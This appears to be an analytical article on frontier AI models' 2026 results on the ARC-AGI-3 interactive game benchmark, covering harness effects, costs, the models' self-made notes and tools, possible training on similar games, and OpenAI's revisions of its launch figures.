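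The jump from 7.8% to 30.2% in 15 days of July may have been less sudden than it looks. The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* that Anthropic's Fable models had reached around 20%, according to ARC Prize. However, ARC Prize's list has no ARC-AGI-3 score for Claude Fable 5, which was released in June.

Many other models still scored low. In October, Inception's Mercury 3 Preview scored 0.17% and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.42%, which would have been ordinary in March. xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 10.05% in September.

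The best result for an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, appears to be 5.81%, for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 on 17 October. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* links to the downloadable weights of an earlier model in the same family, so the October version is probably open too. A score of 5.81% puts open models about where the best commercial ones were in early July. A specialised harness can apparently make up much of the difference, since Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with an offline system that scored 72.56% on private games.

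### GPT-6 Astra at six levels of effort

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six settings of reasoning effort with each harness. The costs are for a full run of the semi-private set, rounded to the nearest $100.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
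| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

With the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves a model's private reasoning and condenses its history, effort hardly mattered. The best and worst scores across effort levels were three points apart, compared with 45 points with the Standard harness. As TNW pointed out, Astra at no effort with the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort without it by 34 points.

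Oddly, "none" scored twice as high as "low" with the Standard harness, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why. One guess is that a model with its private reasoning turned off does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the Standard harness carries forward. At low effort, the model would think briefly in private, and the harness would discard that thinking. This would also fit the high cost of the "none" run, since longer replies add to the history that the harness resends on every turn. Chance may also have contributed if ARC Prize followed its usual practice of scoring a single run.

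In the same row, the adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7% with the reasoning setting at "none". If that setting really turned private reasoning off, the adapter had little or no reasoning to preserve, and most of the gain would have come from compaction. OpenAI's July experiment couldn't separate the effect of preserving reasoning from that of compaction. This row comes closer, but only if "none" works as assumed.

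More effort usually made the runs cheaper. With the adapter, the cost fell with each increase in effort from "none" to "max", presumably because a model that plans well needs fewer turns. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and, by ARC Prize's measurements, were about 3.7 times faster.

Astra still cost more than human testers. The 99.9% run cost about $342 per game. Human testers tried about nine games in a $115 session, or $12.78 per attempt before bonuses. If they solved 42% of their attempts, as they did on the public games, each solved game cost about $35, about a tenth of Astra's cost.

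### Notes in a shorthand of the model's own

In the spring, GPT models had usually replied to the harness with only an action. Astra also left itself notes, recording objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a compact notation it made up for each game. ARC Prize compares the notation to algebra but doesn't consider it a full programming language.

The published examples include several from s5i5. Judging by the notes, the player of this game works a set of coloured mechanisms that can change length, along with a hub that turns. At frame 219, Astra had written:

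```
L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…
```

"L8" is level 8. "hub q2" is an index for how far the hub has turned, in Astra's own numbering, and "(8↓)" probably means that the colour-8 mechanism points down. "14=1" means that the colour-14 mechanism has a length of 1. The note goes on to other lengths, so this line stores the state of the game. At the same frame, Astra had also stored a plan:

```
extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1
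```

Colour 8 extends to length 3, colour 10 retracts to length 2, and then colour 8 retracts to length 1. The order matters because a note that gave only the final lengths would omit the temporary extension of colour 8, and a model reading it on the next turn might try to retract colour 10 immediately.

To carry out the plan, the player has to know where to click. By frame 235, Astra had a line for that too:

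```
9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)
```

Three fragments of notes record that clicking the cell at (39,4) shortens colour 9, clicking (49,18) turns the hub, and clicking (59,11) lengthens colour 14. Together they take up about 110 characters, while a single frame has 4,096 cells. With notes like these, a model can choose its next click without working out the game again from old frames. In cd82, Opus 4.7 found both keys it needed within six steps but never combined them, whereas a plan in Astra's style would have listed them in order on one line.

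In June, ARC Prize observed that Opus 4.8 read the games "as objects & systems, not pictures", a level of abstraction above Opus 4.7. In July, The Decoder reported that Opus 5.0 translated tasks into algebraic notation and worked out reflection equations by itself, which researchers hadn't seen a model do before. Such an equation might place the reflection of an object in column *x* at column 2*m* − *x*, where *m* is the mirror's column. It would still hold when the mirror moved, and shifting the mirror by one column would shift the reflection by two. Opus 4.7 had noticed the mirror effect in the game ar25 by step 4 but got lost when the mirror became movable.

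ARC Prize says Astra's notes are more precise and denser than other models' notes, but not that they are the first of their kind. Its examples can't show how much the notes helped, because ARC Prize chose them from successful play and didn't run Astra without notes. Astra played better with the Provider Adapter harness than with the Standard harness, even though Liu and colleagues found written evidence for far fewer of the mechanics it met. The notes were probably a good substitute for the memory that the Standard harness took away, and their quality is more a sign of Astra's understanding of the games than the source of it.

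Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, felt vindicated. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the robustness of this ability "THE key question" and said nobody yet knew the answer. He also complained that OpenAI had revealed little about how the system works.

### The tools Astra wrote for tu93

ARC Prize also ran Astra in the Duke team's *PRO-LONG* harness, where it could execute code. Astra wrote parsers for the board, models of the game state, search algorithms and planners. It built small software libraries for the more complex games.

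In tu93, a maze game with guards and patrols, Astra began with `maze_solver.py`, which handled navigation. When it met the guards, it added the rules of combat in `combat_solver.py`. Because patrols move, a route that is safe now may not be safe three moves later, so Astra added `patrol_solver.py` to model their movement. A fourth program, `sync_state.py`, compared Astra's predictions with what it observed.

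The last of these does much the same job as the checking tool in Rodionov's harness, but Astra wrote it itself. ARC Prize treats the results as the joint performance of model and tools because the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. Its analysis describes the programs but does not score them.

### An expectation that ARC Prize gave up

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected AI systems to solve some games eventually but to waste actions doing it. Action efficiency would then still have distinguished people from machines, even on games both could finish.

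At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. On a level with a baseline of 40 actions, that would be about 19. The benchmark's score doesn't reflect most of this lead, because a player reaches the maximum score for a level by beating the baseline by 7%.

ARC Prize concluded that the old expectation still holds for brute-force search but not for leading models, which generally play at about human efficiency once they understand a game. Astra could have scored its 62.7% with the Standard harness either by finishing every level of every game with 26% more actions than the baseline, or by playing about 34 of the 55 games at human pace and completing no levels in the rest. Its results on the public games suggest something closer to the second. Liu and colleagues recorded that Astra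 finished 12 of the 25 public games with the Standard harness and all 25 with the adapter.

Opus 5.0 finished five public games that no model had beaten before in ARC Prize's tests, and The Decoder reported that it played four of them at or above human level.

This reasoning risks being circular, since efficient play is one of the main signs that a model has understood a game. A stricter test, which ARC Prize hasn't published, would count the actions a model takes after it correctly states a mechanic.

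Part of Astra's lead over people reflects the rules of the benchmark. The human baseline is a median, so about half of the people who finish a level match or beat it. The human testers also had limited time, which gave them a reason to press a key and see what happened, whereas a model could think between actions without a time limit. But thinking for a long time without understanding the game wouldn't have halved the number of actions.

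### What could explain the rise

ARC Prize attributed Opus 5.0's result to stronger logical reasoning, which it said "enables more autonomous exploration, planning, and execution across unfamiliar environments", according to The Decoder. Those are roughly the abilities the benchmark measures, so this doesn't explain much. If reasoning had improved generally, scores on other reasoning tests should have risen too.

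Scores on some other benchmarks hardly rose as scores on the games climbed. On the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5%, Opus 5.0 scored 90.4% and GPT-6 Astra scored 95.0%. Their Standard scores on the games were 7.8%, 30.2% and 62.7%, respectively. The puzzle scores were near their ceiling and had little room to rise, but Opus 5.0 scored slightly lower than Sol on the puzzles and nearly four times as high on the games. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, Astra scored 61.2 and Sol scored 60.9, according to OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*.

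Astra improved substantially on two tests in which a model carries out a task on a computer over many steps, going from 22.4% to 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science and from 37.3% to 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. It also went from 83.0% to 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but gained less than two points on the software-engineering test DeepSWE. These results are uneven, but on the whole they look more like the effect of training for long tasks than of a general rise in intelligence.

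OpenAI describes the training only in broad terms, as "big bets" on pre-training, reinforcement learning (which rewards a model for attempts that succeed) and alignment, plus targeted training for professional work. In the same post, OpenAI says it trained Astra to pull only the relevant context into its outputs and gave Codex a new feature that lets Astra keep notes when its context window fills up. These details may help explain Astra's success at the games, because a model practiced at choosing what to write down would have a great advantage in the Standard harness, where notes are the only way to keep a conclusion. OpenAI doesn't make this connection, and it may not have trained the model specifically to take notes.

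Better notes can't be the only improvement in Astra. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol retained reasoning and compaction in July, it scored 38.3% on the public games. Astra finished all 25 of them with the same kind of help.

### Whether the labs trained on similar games

Another possibility is that the labs trained their models on games like these. ARC Prize already suspected similar training on its earlier puzzles, because Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' colour code although the prompt didn't mention it. This is good evidence that ARC material was in Gemini 3's training data, but it doesn't show that Google put it there to raise a score, since the puzzles and discussions of them had been on the web for years. It also concerns a different benchmark. In its analysis of Astra, ARC Prize doesn't mention anything similar.

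The Decoder noted that Anthropic developed Opus 5.0 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so the company could have trained the model on similar puzzles. It could have paid people to label useful actions, failed attempts and recoveries in those puzzles, and then used reinforcement learning to reward exploration and self-correction. The Decoder offered this only as a plausible account, and Anthropic hasn't explained the model's gain.

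The best outside evidence comes from Guanghan Ning, who runs a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games called Witness. Opus 5.0 scored 43.4 on it, statistically tied with Claude Fable 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle built from common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought these results were consistent with training on data from the genre, but acknowledged that he couldn't tell from Witness what data Anthropic had used.

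Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the results didn't rule out a broader gain in reasoning. A puzzle made of familiar mechanics may not test novelty, and one bad result on an unusual game could be an isolated lapse. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5.0 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, though it was far behind overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5.0 had improved on Witness as a whole, but by much less.

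Kamradt is right that one game proves little. The difference in size between the two gains is stronger evidence because it covers both full benchmarks. It suggests that some of the improvement was specific to games like ARC-AGI-3's, or at least that it didn't carry over fully to other puzzle games. *SciGame* found a similar limit in GPT-6 Astra, which rarely discovered scientific laws that contradicted what it had learned.

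ARC Prize compares public and semi-private scores, and treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign that the hidden games have leaked or that models have become fitted to them. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.0, the gap grew from 3.5 points to 10.5, but the ratio between the scores fell from 3.5 to 1.35. The result therefore depends on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio, and the comparison isn't informative for models that score nearly 100% on both sets. ARC Prize also relies on personal and contractual relationships with the labs to ensure that they don't misuse its data.

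A leak of the hidden games would be cheating or an accident. Training on thousands of other small games with hidden rules would be a legitimate choice, but the score would then measure practised skill at exploring such games, and readers should expect less of the model on other kinds of tasks.

Some of the progress did not require training on similar games. Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4 came out before the public games did, and they scored between about 30% and 54% on them with code and a good record of the game. With that support, these spring models therefore already had much of the ability. Later models did better with almost no help.

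Training for long interactive tasks seems the most likely main cause of Astra's improvement. It fits the kinds of test on which Astra improved most, and it would produce the habits seen in Astra's replays: keeping track of a state, storing a plan and checking a prediction. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published the data, so people outside the labs don't know how many of the training tasks were puzzle games. Training for long tasks and practice on the format may overlap, since games are an obvious source of long tasks with checkable results. Testing GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra with the same harness on new games from designers outside ARC Prize would help separate the two explanations. If Astra's lead shrank a great deal, practice on the format would be the better explanation.

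### The figures that changed around Astra's launch

OpenAI changed several numbers in its launch post within hours of publishing it on 3 September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies and found that five metrics had changed between 2:23 and 5:20 that afternoon. ARC Prize did not revise the benchmark or its results.

Astra's reported rate of hallucination (false statements presented as fact) fell from 4.2% to 2% and later returned to 4.2%. The reported FrontierMath score of a rival, Claude Fable 5.1, dropped from 87.8% to 78% and had partly recovered by the next day. GPT-5.6 Sol's result on a cybersecurity test rose from 5.5% to 11.5% because OpenAI had used a level of reasoning that it doesn't sell. OpenAI later changed the figure in its post back to 5.5%. Some changes favoured Anthropic, whose models gained on a health benchmark.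 OpenAI told Forlini that it was correcting the figures to give its best estimate of how the models people can use perform.

OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 figure rose from 98.6% in a draft sent to journalists under embargo to above 99.9% in the published post. The draft figure matches what ARC Prize measured at maximum effort with the adapter, and the published figure matches what it measured at high effort. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any effort, so it may simply have replaced the maximum-effort result with the high-effort one.

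The post's results table is more misleading, because it lists 99.9% for Astra in the same row as 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5.0, although only Astra had the memory features. A footnote says that OpenAI changed two settings for Astra and that the changes "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3". TNW argued that the fair comparison with Sol's 7.8% is Astra's 62.7%, which is still an eightfold increase in under two months.

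### The limits ARC Prize set on the result

Greg Brockman of OpenAI presented Astra as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a claim that Marcus disputed the same day. ARC Prize didn't endorse it either. In September, the foundation called Astra "a noticeable step-function change" in what leading models can do, but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Mike Knoop, as quoted by TNW, said, "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It had warned at launch that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove a system had reached AGI.

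The foundation's reasons concern the games. They are deterministic, so an action that worked once will work again in the same situation, and one careful experiment can settle a question. They are also closed, meaning that each level has fixed mechanics and a designed goal, and the game signals when the player reaches it. A scientist or a manager often has none of these advantages. ARC Prize is now considering how a future benchmark could test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the next AI systems.
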